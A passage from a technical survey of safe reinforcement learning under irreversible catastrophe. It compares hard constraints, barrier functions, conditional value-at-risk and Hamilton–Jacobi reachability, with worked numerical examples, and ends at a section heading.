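Under the lower bound, a stricter limit on catastrophes permits more of them in total before the worst-case guarantee on reward becomes informative. If the limit is 0.01 catastrophes per episode, neither d nor ρ can exceed 0.01. By the same rough calculation, if a whole episode is worth 1, average regret falls below 1 only after about 26,000 episodes, in which the limit permits about 260 catastrophes. If the limit is one catastrophe per million episodes, the agent needs about 2.6 trillion episodes, in which the limit permits 2.6 million catastrophes.

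### Constraints at every step

Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) come closer to a ban in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. They require the safety cost of every transition to stay within a fixed limit, so a low safety cost on one step cannot make up for a high one on another. They call an action unsafe if any of its possible results would break the limit, however improbable. A state is unsafe if every action available in it is unsafe.

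Shi and colleagues argue that ergodicity has to fail in this setting, because no algorithm could avoid the unsafe states if the agent could end up in any state from any other. Their argument requires a stronger condition than ergodicity in the usual sense. Unsafe states must remain possible whatever the agent does, since otherwise the agent could follow a policy that avoids them. Much of learning theory assumes ergodicity so that the agent can recover from mistakes, but Shi and colleagues drop the assumption so that the agent can avoid making them. Their model doesn't specify whether a violation would be reversible.

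The agent starts inside a small set of states and actions known to be safe. It extends this set by working backwards from the last step of the episode, keeping only actions whose possible results all allow a safe continuation. This also rules out states that lead inevitably to a violation. To estimate the safety of transitions it has never tried, the agent assumes that safety costs depend linearly on known features. Regret then grows roughly as √K over K episodes.

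The agent must also know in advance every state each action might lead to, though not how probable each one is. Shi and colleagues explain that an agent that wrongly believes an action might lead to an unsafe state will never try it, even if it is the best one available, while an agent that overlooks a real possibility will eventually run into it. This requirement may be realistic for a robot in a warehouse, but people don't have a complete list of the possible consequences of a new technology.

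In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) don't assume a known safe policy, but they let the agent break the limit while it learns. They add up the excess at every step, and nothing can offset it. In the worst case, the total grows as √K. When Liu and colleagues drop the assumption of a known safe policy, they add up the differences between expected cost and the limit over all episodes, including negative differences. By that measure, 100 episodes with an expected cost of 0.02 followed by 100 at 0 amount to no violation of a limit of 0.01.

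### The minus-infinity barrier

In *Assured RL*, Castellano and colleagues express an absolute ban as part of the agent's value. They add a barrier function to the expected return. The barrier is 0 if the policy has no chance of ever making a forbidden transition, and minus infinity if it has any chance at all:

value of π = expected return of π + F(π), where F(π) is 0 or −∞.

Castellano and colleagues prove that, for bounded rewards, maximizing this sum gives the same result as maximizing reward subject to the ban.

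The barrier depends on whether a violation is possible, not on how probable it is. A policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe and a policy with a one-in-two chance both have a value of minus infinity, so they tie. If every policy carries some risk, they all tie and the problem has no solution. This is probably the normal situation outside simple models. In Greaves's example, helping someone across the road might lead to a dictatorship a century later. The same is true of staying at home. An absolute ban on any chance of existential catastrophe would therefore rule out every option.

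Absoluteness also makes heavy demands on evidence. Castellano and colleagues (2021) show that an agent can work out which actions are safe if it knows which transitions are possible, and needs no estimate of their probabilities. To find every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to try each action in each state N times, where

N ≥ (1/μ) · ln(2S²A/δ).

Here μ is the smallest non-zero transition probability, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With 20 states, four actions and δ = 0.01, N is about 1,270 if the rarest transition happens one time in 100, and about 12.7 billion if it happens one time in a billion. The method is efficient compared with learning the best policy, as the paper claims, but only when no danger is very rare. The method also requires a simulator or some other way to sample transitions freely.

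Without a simulator, the agent may have to violate a constraint to learn it. The learning rule in *Assured RL* starts with a barrier of 0 everywhere, so it treats every action as safe. When the agent observes damage, the rule sets the barrier for that action to minus infinity, and later updates pass this information back to earlier states. A single observation is enough. This works for a robot that someone can repair between episodes, but it would not help with an event that could happen only once, because the agent would have to observe the event before learning to avoid it.

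Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem in which an agent penalized only after dangerous actions stops receiving penalties once it behaves safely, and gradually loses its knowledge of the danger. In their tests on simulated robots, standard methods with a limit of 0 kept violating it even after training had stabilized. Their solution is a safety index that rises before harm occurs, for example as a vehicle gets closer to an obstacle and approaches it faster. The zero violation in the title applies to the policy at the end of training, not to the training itself. The method suits dangers with measurable warning signs.

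### Thresholds, budgets and rankings

One way to deal with ties is to allow a small probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a constraint that requires the agent to stay within a safe set over the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a threshold lets researchers study systems in which no policy is certain to be safe. If the horizon covers the agent's entire working life, the total risk stays within δ, whereas a per-episode limit lets it accumulate beyond δ.

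A threshold replaces one large group of policies treated as equally risky with two smaller groups. With δ = 0.001, policies with risks of one in a billion and nine in 10,000 both pass, and only their rewards distinguish them. Policies with risks of 11 in 10,000 and one in two both fail. If the safest available policy has a risk of 0.002, the problem again has no solution.

Castellano and colleagues suggest a damage budget instead. With probability 1, the agent must suffer at most Δ units of damage in a run, and it tracks how much of the budget remains. They calculate the smallest budget that makes each action safe by assuming the worst possible result at every step, followed by the agent's best response. A company might accept the loss of five drones, for example, as long as it is certain not to lose a sixth. But no finite budget is certain to be enough if the danger never goes away, as when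 every flight has a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash and the flights never stop. For an event such as human extinction, the only sensible budget is 0, which brings back the original ban.

A third option, called lexicographic ranking, is to rank policies first by risk and use reward only to break ties. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in a finite decision process, an idealized version of their method converges to the lowest attainable risk and then to the highest reward among policies with that risk. If risk-free policies exist, the method finds the one with the highest reward. If none exist, it still selects a policy, choosing a risk of one in a billion over a risk of one in two. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in simulation, where violations do no harm.

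Of the three replies, this one keeps the most of the spirit of a ban while avoiding its worst failure. It is still extreme in another way, because the agent gives up any amount of reward for the slightest reduction in risk. When risk cannot be zero, Wagner and colleagues also measure it by discounted cost, so a later catastrophe counts for less. With γ = 0.99, a certain catastrophe at step 1,000 has a cost of about 0.00004, while a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe at the start has a cost of 0.0001. The certain catastrophe therefore ranks as safer. Ranking by the undiscounted probability of a violation would avoid this.

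### What the designer has to decide

None of these constraints depends on whether a violation is recoverable. The cost function marks certain states or actions as forbidden, and the agent treats them the same whether the damage would last a second or forever. In *Assured RL*, damage moves the agent to a terminal state that it never leaves, but Castellano and colleagues assume this so that the agent can learn in episodes, and the next episode starts afresh.

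Designers often do think about recovery when they choose what to forbid. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone that can tolerate a short period of high energy use but must not run out of battery, and conclude that a limit on every step can be too strict. The judgment that high energy use matters less than an empty battery is their own, and the mathematics would be the same if a designer limited energy use at every step and so forbade something harmless.

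The results in the six test cases depend heavily on this choice. The table gives them for three possible bans. The third forbids any action that is unsafe by Kosoy's definition, meaning that it lowers the best attainable long-run value.

| Case | Ban on any reward below 0 | Ban on any reward below 1 | Ban on lowering the best attainable long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temporary setback | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |
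| 2. Single large loss | Violation | Violation | Allowed |
| 3. Closed trap | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
| 4. Trap with a narrow exit | Allowed | Violation | Violation |
| 5. Trap with an unused exit | Allowed | Violation | Allowed |
| 6. Permanent plateau | Allowed | Allowed | Violation |

The first ban covers only the single large loss, from which the agent recovers at the next step. The second forbids a 100-step setback and a closed trap equally. The third singles out the irrecoverable losses, but only because the designer has already used V* to identify them, so the constraint enforces a distinction that was made beforehand.

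Some constraints refer to recovery directly. Wachi and colleagues mention the requirement, proposed in 2012, that an agent must always be able to return to its safe starting state, but it is not among the seven formulations whose relationships they analyze. Even this requirement might not rule out the loss in case 6, since an agent could still be able to return to the start after the better route had closed. Limits on harm or income would not rule it out either. To forbid the action that closes the route, someone has to know beforehand that the route exists and where it leads.

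## Conditional value-at-risk and the worst share of outcomes

When every available policy carries some risk, a designer can give bad outcomes extra weight instead of forbidding them. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, scores a policy by its average return in the worst share α of cases. At α = 0.05, the score is the average return over the worst 5% of runs. The measure comes from finance. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, note that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, replaced an older measure, value-at-risk, with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

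### Reweighting the worst outcomes

Value-at-risk is a single point of the distribution. For a random return Z, VaR_β(Z) is the smallest number z such that the return is at most z with probability at least β. CVaR averages these points over the whole lower tail:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(Z) dβ.

The average matters because value-at-risk does not depend on how bad things get beyond its cut-off. Majumdar and Pavone compare two sets of possible costs. The first is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and the second is 1, 1.99 or 10 billion, with the same probabilities. At the 30% level, value-at-risk is 2 for the first set and 1.99 for the second, so the second looks slightly better by that measure. CVaR, which here averages the highest 30% of costs, is about 2.7 for the first and 6.7 billion for the second.

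An equivalent formula, the dual form, treats CVaR as an expectation under altered probabilities. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, write it as

CVaR_α(Z) = min E[ξZ], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1,

where ξ is a weight on each outcome. An imaginary opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. At α = 1 the opponent can change nothing, and CVaR is the ordinary expected return. As α approaches 0, the opponent can move all the probability to the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is, so CVaR becomes the worst case.

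Suppose policy A earns 1,000 in almost every run but has a 0.1% chance of entering the closed trap at the start and earning 0. Policy B earns 975 for certain. At α = 0.05, the worst 5% of A's runs consist of the 0.1% that end in the trap and another 4.9% that earn 1,000, so A scores 980.

| α | Weighted chance of the trap | Score of A | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 999 | A |
| 0.05 | 2% | 980 | A |
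| 0.04 | 2.5% | 975 | Tie |
| 0.01 | 10% | 900 | B |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | B |

CVaR multiplies the weight of a rare disaster by at most 1/α. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, prove the general version for any loss Y that is never negative:

CVaR_α(Y) ≤ E(Y)/α.

CVaR_α(Y) is the minimum of s + E[max(Y − s, 0)]/α over all real numbers s, so setting s = 0 proves the bound. Measured as a shortfall from 1,000, A's expected loss is 1, so its CVaR at α = 0.01 is at most 1/0.01 = 100, and it is exactly 100.

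For any α above 0, a disaster can be rare enough for a modest gain to outweigh it. If the chance of the trap were one in a million, A would score 999.9 at α = 0.01 and beat B again. A tenfold error in the estimated probability has the same effect as a tenfold change in α, provided the disaster stays rarer than α. Estimates for dangers without a track record can easily differ by more than that, so the choice of estimate may matter more than the choice of α.

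The weight stops growing once the probability of disaster reaches α. At α = 0.01, a policy with a 1% chance of the trap and a policy with a 99% chance both score 0. Lowering α makes the agent more cautious but also widens the range of risks that get the same score. At α = 0.000001, every policy with at least a one-in-a-million chance of the trap scores 0.

### Equal returns, different futures

Replacing the trap in policy A with the single large loss of case 2 leaves every figure in the table unchanged, because that loss also results in a return of 0 at T = 1,000. This is true even though the agent recovers from the loss at the next step but never recovers from the trap.

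Conditional value-at-risk is law invariant, meaning that it gives two policies the same score if they have the same distribution of returns. Expected return and the worst case have this property too. Majumdar and Pavone make it one of their axioms for any sensible measure of a robot's risk. They imagine an agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover whatever the robot may cost, including repairs. If two tasks have the same distribution of costs, the agency should require the same deposit for both. This is reasonable as long as money can make up for every loss, which assumes that recovery is always possible.

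The next table gives the CVaR at α = 0.01 of a policy with a 0.1% chance of each event. The value for case 6 assumes that the agent would not have taken the better route anyway.

| Event | CVaR, T = 1,000 | CVaR, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1. Temporary setback | 990 | 9,990 |
| 2. Single large loss | 900 | 9,900 |
| 3. Closed trap | 900 | 9,000 |
| 4. Trap with a narrow exit | 900.9 | 9,009.9 |
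| 5. Trap with an unused exit | 900 | 9,000 |
| 6. Permanent plateau | 1,000 | 10,000 |

CVaR, like the returns, distinguishes case 2 from case 3 at the longer horizon, but it does not distinguish case 3 from case 5 at any horizon. Like V^π, it depends on what the policy will actually earn.

Another weakness of CVaR is that, at a low α, it can give the same score whether recovery is impossible or probable. In Case 4, once the agent is in the trap, its return is 0 with 99% probability, so its CVaR is 0 for every α up to 0.99, as in the closed trap. Even if an exit existed 90% of the time, CVaR at α = 0.05 would still be 0, because the worst 5% of cases would all lack an exit. An expected-value measure such as Greaves's at least rises with the chance of escape.

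### When the agent judges the risk again

These scores are static, meaning they apply CVaR once, at the start, to the total return. An agent that acts over many steps can reassess the risk along the way and may then prefer a different plan.

In a small example from Gagne and Dayan's *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021), an agent's first move has a 90% chance of returning 2 and a 10% chance of leading to state B, where the agent chooses again. In B, a safe option returns 0, while a risky one returns 1 with 90% probability and −2 with 10%.

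At the start, with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of cases are exactly those in which the agent reaches B. They average 0 if the agent plans to take the safe option there, and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 if it plans to take the risky one, so it plans to take the risky one. If it reaches B and applies CVaR at α = 0.1 again, only the worst tenth of the outcomes in B count, which gives −2 for the risky option and 0 for the safe one. The agent therefore switches to the safe option, although it has learned nothing its plan had not already accounted for. This reversal is called time inconsistency.

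Gagne and Dayan call the rule that causes it fixed CVaR, because α stays the same while the distribution changes. They describe two versions that avoid the reversal:

- Precommitted CVaR keeps judging every choice by its effect on the static score at the start, which amounts to adjusting α along the way. Since B makes up the whole of the worst tenth, all its outcomes count equally, so α rises from 0.1 to 1 there and the agent sticks to the risky option.
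- Nested CVaR keeps α constant but works backwards from the last choice, applying CVaR at each step to the scores of the possible next states. The agent takes the safe option in B, and at the start it already counts on doing so.

Precommitted CVaR is hard to compute because the best action in a state depends on how the agent got there. A 2015 method treats the current α as part of the state and multiplies it at each step by the dual weight ξ of the state the agent reaches. This was meant to produce a single policy that is optimal for every starting α, but a 2023 counterexample showed that the method can return a suboptimal policy.

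Godbout and Durand explain that the method fails because the value it assigns to a policy is only an upper bound on the policy's static CVaR. The worst cases may therefore be worse than the computed figure, which is the wrong direction of error for a safety measure. The error arises when the weights that pick out the true worst cases would also change the agent's current α, and therefore the policy's actions.

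Godbout and Durand also prove that in some decision processes no single deterministic policy of this kind is optimal at every starting level. In their example, agents that start at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a current α of 0.5, yet each needs a different action there. They recommend finding a separate policy for each risk level of interest, which gives up the method's main attraction, that one policy covers every level.

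### How caution compounds

Nested CVaR is easier to compute, but it can multiply the weight of a disaster by up to 1/α at every step, or by up to 1/αᵏ for a disaster that takes k unlucky steps.

Gagne and Dayan extend their example to show this. Whatever the agent does in B, three further unlucky steps, each with a probability of 10%, now lead to a loss of 5. At the start, the chance of this loss is 1 in 10,000. At α = 0.1, the nested agent multiplies the weight of each of the four unlucky steps by 10, so it acts as if the loss were certain and takes a sure loss of 4 at the first step instead. The remote loss barely affects the other two versions.

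A second paper, Gagne and Dayan's *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), considers a series of favorable bets, each with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR scores each bet as a certain loss, so 100 bets score −100. The static CVaR of the same 100 bets is about 69, because even in the worst tenth of cases the agent wins most of them.

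In the same paper, Gagne and Dayan consider an agent that gets a reward of 1 if it survives a number of steps, with a 5% chance of dying at each. Under nested CVaR at α = 0.1, the 5% hazard counts as 50%, so a reward two steps away is worth 0.25 instead of its expected value of 0.90. They show that this is equivalent to ordinary discounting with a factor of 0.5 in place of 0.95. An agent that fears death more therefore values the distant future less and has less reason to protect it.

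But nesting does not always increase caution. The static CVaR of the reward two steps away is only 0.025, because the two hazards have a combined probability of 9.75% and so make up nearly all of the worst 10% of cases.

Nested CVaR is not law-invariant. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that its value can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. It can also depend on when the uncertainty is resolved. At α = 0.1, a 1% chance of earning 0 instead of 1 has a value of 0.9 if a single step decides the outcome, but 0 if the loss requires two bad steps in a row, each with a 10% probability.

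This extra sensitivity does not help identify irreversible losses. If the first step settles whether the event occurs, the closed trap and the single large loss still have the same nested score at T = 1,000. Cases 3 and 5 match at every horizon.

Majumdar and Pavone recommend the nested form for tasks with many steps, though they concede that the result is harder to interpret than the risk of a total. They ask whether a measure can be both time-consistent and easy to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, every time-consistent measure must have the nested form, which limits the options. Time consistency is also a weak requirement by itself. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs step-by-step risk measures that make a policy time-consistent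 if no other policy uniformly beats it.

### After a near miss

When an agent escapes a disaster, its distribution of returns changes, and the versions of CVaR respond differently. Fixed CVaR no longer includes the danger once it has passed. At α = 0.01, policy A scores 900 before the first step and 1,000 after the agent has avoided the trap, although the policy would be just as dangerous the next time.

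With precommitted CVaR, good luck makes the agent more cautious. In the example with a 5% hazard, an agent that starts at α = 0.3 moves to 0.26 after surviving one step and to 0.22 after surviving two. Runs that end in death on the first step take up 5 percentage points of the worst 30%. The remaining 25 points are spread over the 95% of runs that survive, and 25/95 is about 26%. Gagne and Dayan call this an inverted "house money" effect, since gamblers who are ahead tend to take more risk. In their simulation, a precommitted agent that has to get past a lava pit takes a fairly risky route at first and keeps further away from the pit later.

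Bad luck has the opposite effect. In another of their simulations, the agent can head for a goal worth 3 or quit and lose 2, and stray moves may push it towards a pit where it would lose 15. With a starting α of 0.18, the precommitted agent keeps heading for the goal even in the row next to the pit. An agent that started in that row with the same α would try to quit. Pressing on is right by the standard the agent set at the start. But it makes the agent least cautious when it is closest to disaster, which would be a strange rule for a civilization that had already drifted towards a point of no return.

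Near misses also don't show up in the returns, because a run in which the agent narrowly avoids the trap earns the same 1,000 as one in which it was never in danger. Someone who estimates policy A's CVaR from 1,000 recorded runs has a 37% chance of finding no disaster among them, and would then give A a perfect score at every α. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues note that a smaller α requires more samples, because the score then depends on rarer events. For a disaster that can happen only once, the estimate has to come from a model of how it might happen.

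### Where CVaR is useful

A defender of CVaR can reply that it suits losses that recur and that money can cover. *A Risk-Sensitive Finite-Time Reachability Approach for Safety of Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2019) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that harmful events are likely to happen at some time but unlikely to happen all the time. Majumdar and Pavone suggest that expressing costs in money could help with insurance for robots. A company with 10,000 drones can safely ignore whether a damaged drone is reparable if the cost already includes the price of a replacement.

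This is a good defense of CVaR in its usual applications, but it doesn't extend to existential catastrophe, where there are no other runs whose gains could offset the loss. Repetition also weakens the case for CVaR itself. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) points out that fluctuations average out over many runs, which makes expected value a natural objective. His example of a decision that calls for more caution is choosing a treatment for a single patient, where an aggressive plan may be best for most people but harmful to a few.

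A designer can also apply CVaR to damage instead of reward. Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues measure how far a system strays outside its safe range at the worst moment of a run, and take the CVaR of that maximum. In one of their examples, the damage is the overflow from stormwater tanks. The score then reflects both the probability and size of an overflow, whereas a limit on the probability of overflow does not distinguish small overflows from large ones.

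However, a maximum does not measure duration, so an overflow that lasts an hour and one that never ends can score the same. The designer could instead define damage as the drop in the best attainable long-run value, V*. With a 0.1% chance of each event and α = 0.01, the closed trap would then score 0.1 and the single large loss 0. The designer would have to work out V* first, as with the ban on lowering it.

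CVaR is most useful where an absolute ban leaves the agent with no way to choose. Majumdar and Pavone observe that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage. If damage is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.0000001 for a policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash and 0.1 for a policy with a one-in-1,000 chance. The agent can therefore rank the two policies even though neither is safe, which it could not do under the minus-infinity barrier. At α = 0, CVaR is the worst-case damage, which is 1 for both policies, so the agent can no longer rank them and the ban applies again.

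Agents that operate indefinitely need a different version of CVaR. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, object that static CVaR requires either unlimited memory or a date after which new observations no longer count. They instead use the long-run average of the CVaR of the reward at each step. To choose between policies, they suggest assuming that some policy leads from every state to every other. Xia and Glynn (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion*, likewise consider only policies under which the process is ergodic, so its starting state makes no difference in the long run.

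A closed trap violates both assumptions. Under policy A, the reward at a late step is 0 in 0.1% of all possible runs, so its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 0.9. But an agent that estimates this CVaR from its own recent rewards will get 1 if it avoided the trap and 0 if it fell in, however long it collects data.

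## Reachability of failure and loss of reachable states

Reachability analysis examines which states an agent can still reach. The agent's rewards, by contrast, reveal a trap only after the agent has entered it, and may never reveal the loss of a better route. Control engineers use reachability analysis to find the states from which nobody can prevent a failure that the designer specified in advance. Researchers who study side effects use it without specifying a failure, and measure an action's harm by how many states it makes unreachable.

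### The point of no return

The standard method in control engineering is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which takes its name from the differential equation it solves. The designer first chooses a safety margin g, a number that is positive in safe states and zero or negative once the system has failed. For a car approaching a wall, g can be the distance to the wall in meters. The score of a run is the lowest margin it ever reaches, so a good stretch cannot offset a crash. The value of a state x is then

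V(x) = min_d max_u min_t g(xₜ),

where u is the control, d is a disturbance such as wind or ice, and xₜ is the state at time t. The formula describes a game in which the controller tries to keep the lowest margin high and an opponent picks the disturbance that makes it as low as possible. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, give the opponent a further advantage, since it sees the controller's current move before responding, though not the controller's later moves.

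From any state x where V(x) is zero or negative, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. These states make up the backward reachable tube. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) distinguishes the tube from the backward reachable set, which contains only the states that lead to failure at exactly the end of the period. Safety analysis needs the tube because failures before the end also matter. If the period has no end, the states outside the tube are those from which some policy avoids failure forever.

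A car at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs v²/(2a) meters to stop. With no disturbance, the value of approaching a wall x meters away is therefore

V = x − v²/(2a).

A car traveling at 20 meters per second and braking at 8 meters per second squared needs 25 meters to stop. If the driver notices the wall from 20 meters away, V is −5, meaning the car is 5 meters short. Under full braking, it hits the wall about 1.4 seconds later at about 9 meters per second. Until then, the margin is still positive and nothing has been damaged, but the crash is already unavoidable. Ord likewise dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return.

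A disturbance enlarges the tube. If ice may reduce the deceleration to 5, the worst-case stopping distance is 40 meters. A car 30 meters from the wall is then in the tube, even though it would stop in time on a dry road. Being in the tube therefore means that nobody can guarantee safety, though failure may not be certain. In their survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) warn that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative. The guarantee of safety outside the tube covers only the disturbances the designer allowed for. If black ice reduced the deceleration to 1, the car would need 200 meters to stop.

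To compute the tube, engineers usually divide the possible states into a grid. They start with V equal to g everywhere and then repeatedly apply the update

V(x) ← min{g(x), max_u min_d V(next state)}.

The first pass finds the states from which failure is unavoidable within one step, the second finds those within two steps, and so on until the values stop changing. Akametalu and colleagues apply the method to a vehicle that must keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed at or below 3, with an acceleration of at most 2. Moving toward 4 at top speed, the vehicle needs 2.25 units to stop, so it can no longer avoid failure once it passes 1.75. Their grid has 161 points for position and 161 for speed, or about 26,000 points. A six-dimensional grid of the same fineness would have about 17 trillion. Ganai and colleagues report that six dimensions is about the practical limit of the grid method.

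### Dead ends in intensive care

Worst-case planning has little use in medicine, because almost any patient might die of something unexpected and would therefore be in the tube. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) uses probabilities instead. A dead end is a state that leads to a bad final outcome with probability 1, whatever treatment the patient receives. In a rescue state, the right treatments lead to a good outcome with probability 1, but many patients are in neither kind of state.

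A patient in a dead end may live for days, and doctors may still have many choices to make, so the value function has to reflect the final outcome. Fatemi and colleagues give a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The best attainable value of a state is then the negative of the lowest achievable probability of a bad outcome. If the best course of treatment leaves a 30% risk of death, the value is −0.3. They prove that a state is a dead end exactly when every treatment has a value of −1.

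The same values give a rule for avoiding dangerous treatments. If Q_D(s, a) is the value of giving treatment a in state s, then 1 + Q_D(s, a) is the best remaining chance of a good outcome. The probability that a policy chooses that treatment should be no higher than this chance. For example, a treatment that leaves at best a 20% chance of recovery should be chosen at most 20% of the time. The rule limits the use of dangerous treatments but does not identify the best treatment, which would require far more data.

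Fatemi and colleagues tested the method on hospital records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. The records contain 44 measurements in four-hour steps and 25 treatment choices, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. One neural network summarized each patient's history as a state, a second estimated the risk of death, and a third estimated the chance of recovery. The results come from a fifth of the patients, whose records the researchers did not use for training.

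By these estimates, more than 12% of the treatments given to nonsurvivors 24 hours before death were harmful, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. Forty-eight hours before death, 2.7% of nonsurvivors already appeared to be in a dead end, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Warnings also lasted longer for patients who died. About a third of nonsurvivors stayed under the more serious "red" warning for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

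These figures are good evidence that the method detects serious deterioration, but weaker evidence that it detects dead ends. In theory only a value of −1 identifies a dead end, but Fatemi and colleagues set the threshold for a red warning at −0.25 because the networks' estimates contain errors. The test group had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. If the 48-hour percentages apply to the whole group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who survived, and those five cannot have been in a dead end. Fatemi and colleagues caution against reading the red warnings as mathematical dead ends.

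The records also make it hard to distinguish patients who could not be saved from those whom staff had stopped trying to save. The study marks "death" at the last record of a patient who died, which may be when staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. Even perfect records would not show what another treatment would have achieved. A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives more weight to bad possibilities and uses hourly records of 6,188 patients, but it also has to infer the outcomes of untried treatments from past care.

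### How discounting can hide a point of no return

Systems with many dimensions are too large for a grid, so researchers train neural networks to approximate V from sampled runs. But the update for V has more than one solution, so training can settle on a wrong one. Suppose g is never below −10 and a network starts with a guess of −1,000 for every state. The smaller of g and −1,000 is always −1,000, so the update never changes the guess, and every state looks lost.

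A discount factor removes the false solutions by making the update a contraction. Each application shrinks the gap between any two guesses by at least a fixed proportion, so every starting guess leads to the same answer. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes a widely used version by Fisac and colleagues, in which the discount factor γ is the probability that the run continues after each step. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) adds a discount for the same reason.

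However, the answer is no longer exactly the original V. In the version by Akametalu and colleagues, L is the highest possible margin, and the value of a run is

Z = L + min_t γᵗ(g(xₜ) − L).

Suppose the margin stays at its maximum of 10 until an unavoidable failure n steps later, when it drops to −1. The undiscounted value is −1 however far away the failure is, but Z is 10 − 11γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, Z is positive if the failure is 10 or more steps away, so the state looks safe. The threshold rises to 96 steps with γ = 0.999 and 954 with γ = 0.9999. The version by Fisac and colleagues gives the same numbers in this example.

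This error is dangerous because it affects the states where the most time passes between the loss and any visible damage. Akametalu and colleagues prove that the set where Z ≤ 0 never contains a safe state but may omit lost ones. They give a corrected threshold, L(1 − γ^τ), which catches every lost state if the lowest margin always occurs within τ steps. With L = 10, γ = 0.99 and τ = 100, the threshold is about 6.3, so it also flags some safe states, such as one whose margin is always 5. The designer must also know τ, the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the lowest margin.

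One alternative is to avoid the discount. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does this by working backwards over a limited period. Another is to discount in a way that preserves the sign of the value. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, a paper from July 2026, multiply the margin itself by the discount. In the version for avoiding failure, a run has the value

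min_t γᵗg(xₜ).

Multiplying g by a positive factor doesn't change its sign, so a lost state always has a negative value. The table shows the results for the same example with γ = 0.99.

| Steps until unavoidable failure | Undiscounted value | Akametalu and colleagues | El-Hajj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1 | −0.46 | −0.95 |
| 10 | −1 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| 100 | −1 | 5.97 | −0.37 |
| 1,000 | −1 | 10.00 | −0.00004 |

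El-Hajj and colleagues took this discounted value from earlier work and supplied the missing update rule. They prove that the rule is a contraction whose only solution is that value. In a test with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle, the boundary of the unsafe set closely matched the one computed without discounting.

The result solves the problem in principle, but distant failures remain hard to learn. Over unlimited time, the discounted margin of a state that stays safe forever shrinks towards zero, so every safe state has a value of exactly 0. To recognize a failure 1,000 steps away, a network would have to distinguish 0 from −0.00004. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training a network with their rule always converges, and their model does not yet include disturbances.

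*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, October 2026) includes disturbances and combines safety with reward. It trains one network to estimate how safe the current policy is and another to estimate its reward, then caps the reward estimate at the safety estimate, so an agent gains nothing from a high-reward action that leads to failure. The safety network has to learn faster because the policy it evaluates keeps changing.

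Rao and colleagues prove that, for processes with finitely many states and under several technical assumptions, learning converges to the highest reward attainable without ever leaving the safe set. They assume, among other things, that learning ends up close enough to a safe solution and that the designer multiplies the safety margin by a number large enough to keep the cap from interfering with safe rewards. This number is about 1,000 if γ = 0.99, the maximum reward per step is 1 and the least safe acceptable policy has a safety value of 0.1.

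In 11 simulated robot tasks with an adversarial disturbance, each tested over 1,500 runs, the method's highest average safety cost was 0.03 per run. Some standard methods averaged above 1, and one reached 153. But Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee no longer holds once neural networks replace exact tables. Their safety estimate also uses the discount by Fisac and colleagues, so it identifies the true safe set only as γ approaches 1. Neither new method yet combines the exact unsafe set, disturbances and a proof that covers neural networks.

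### Counting the states an action puts out of reach

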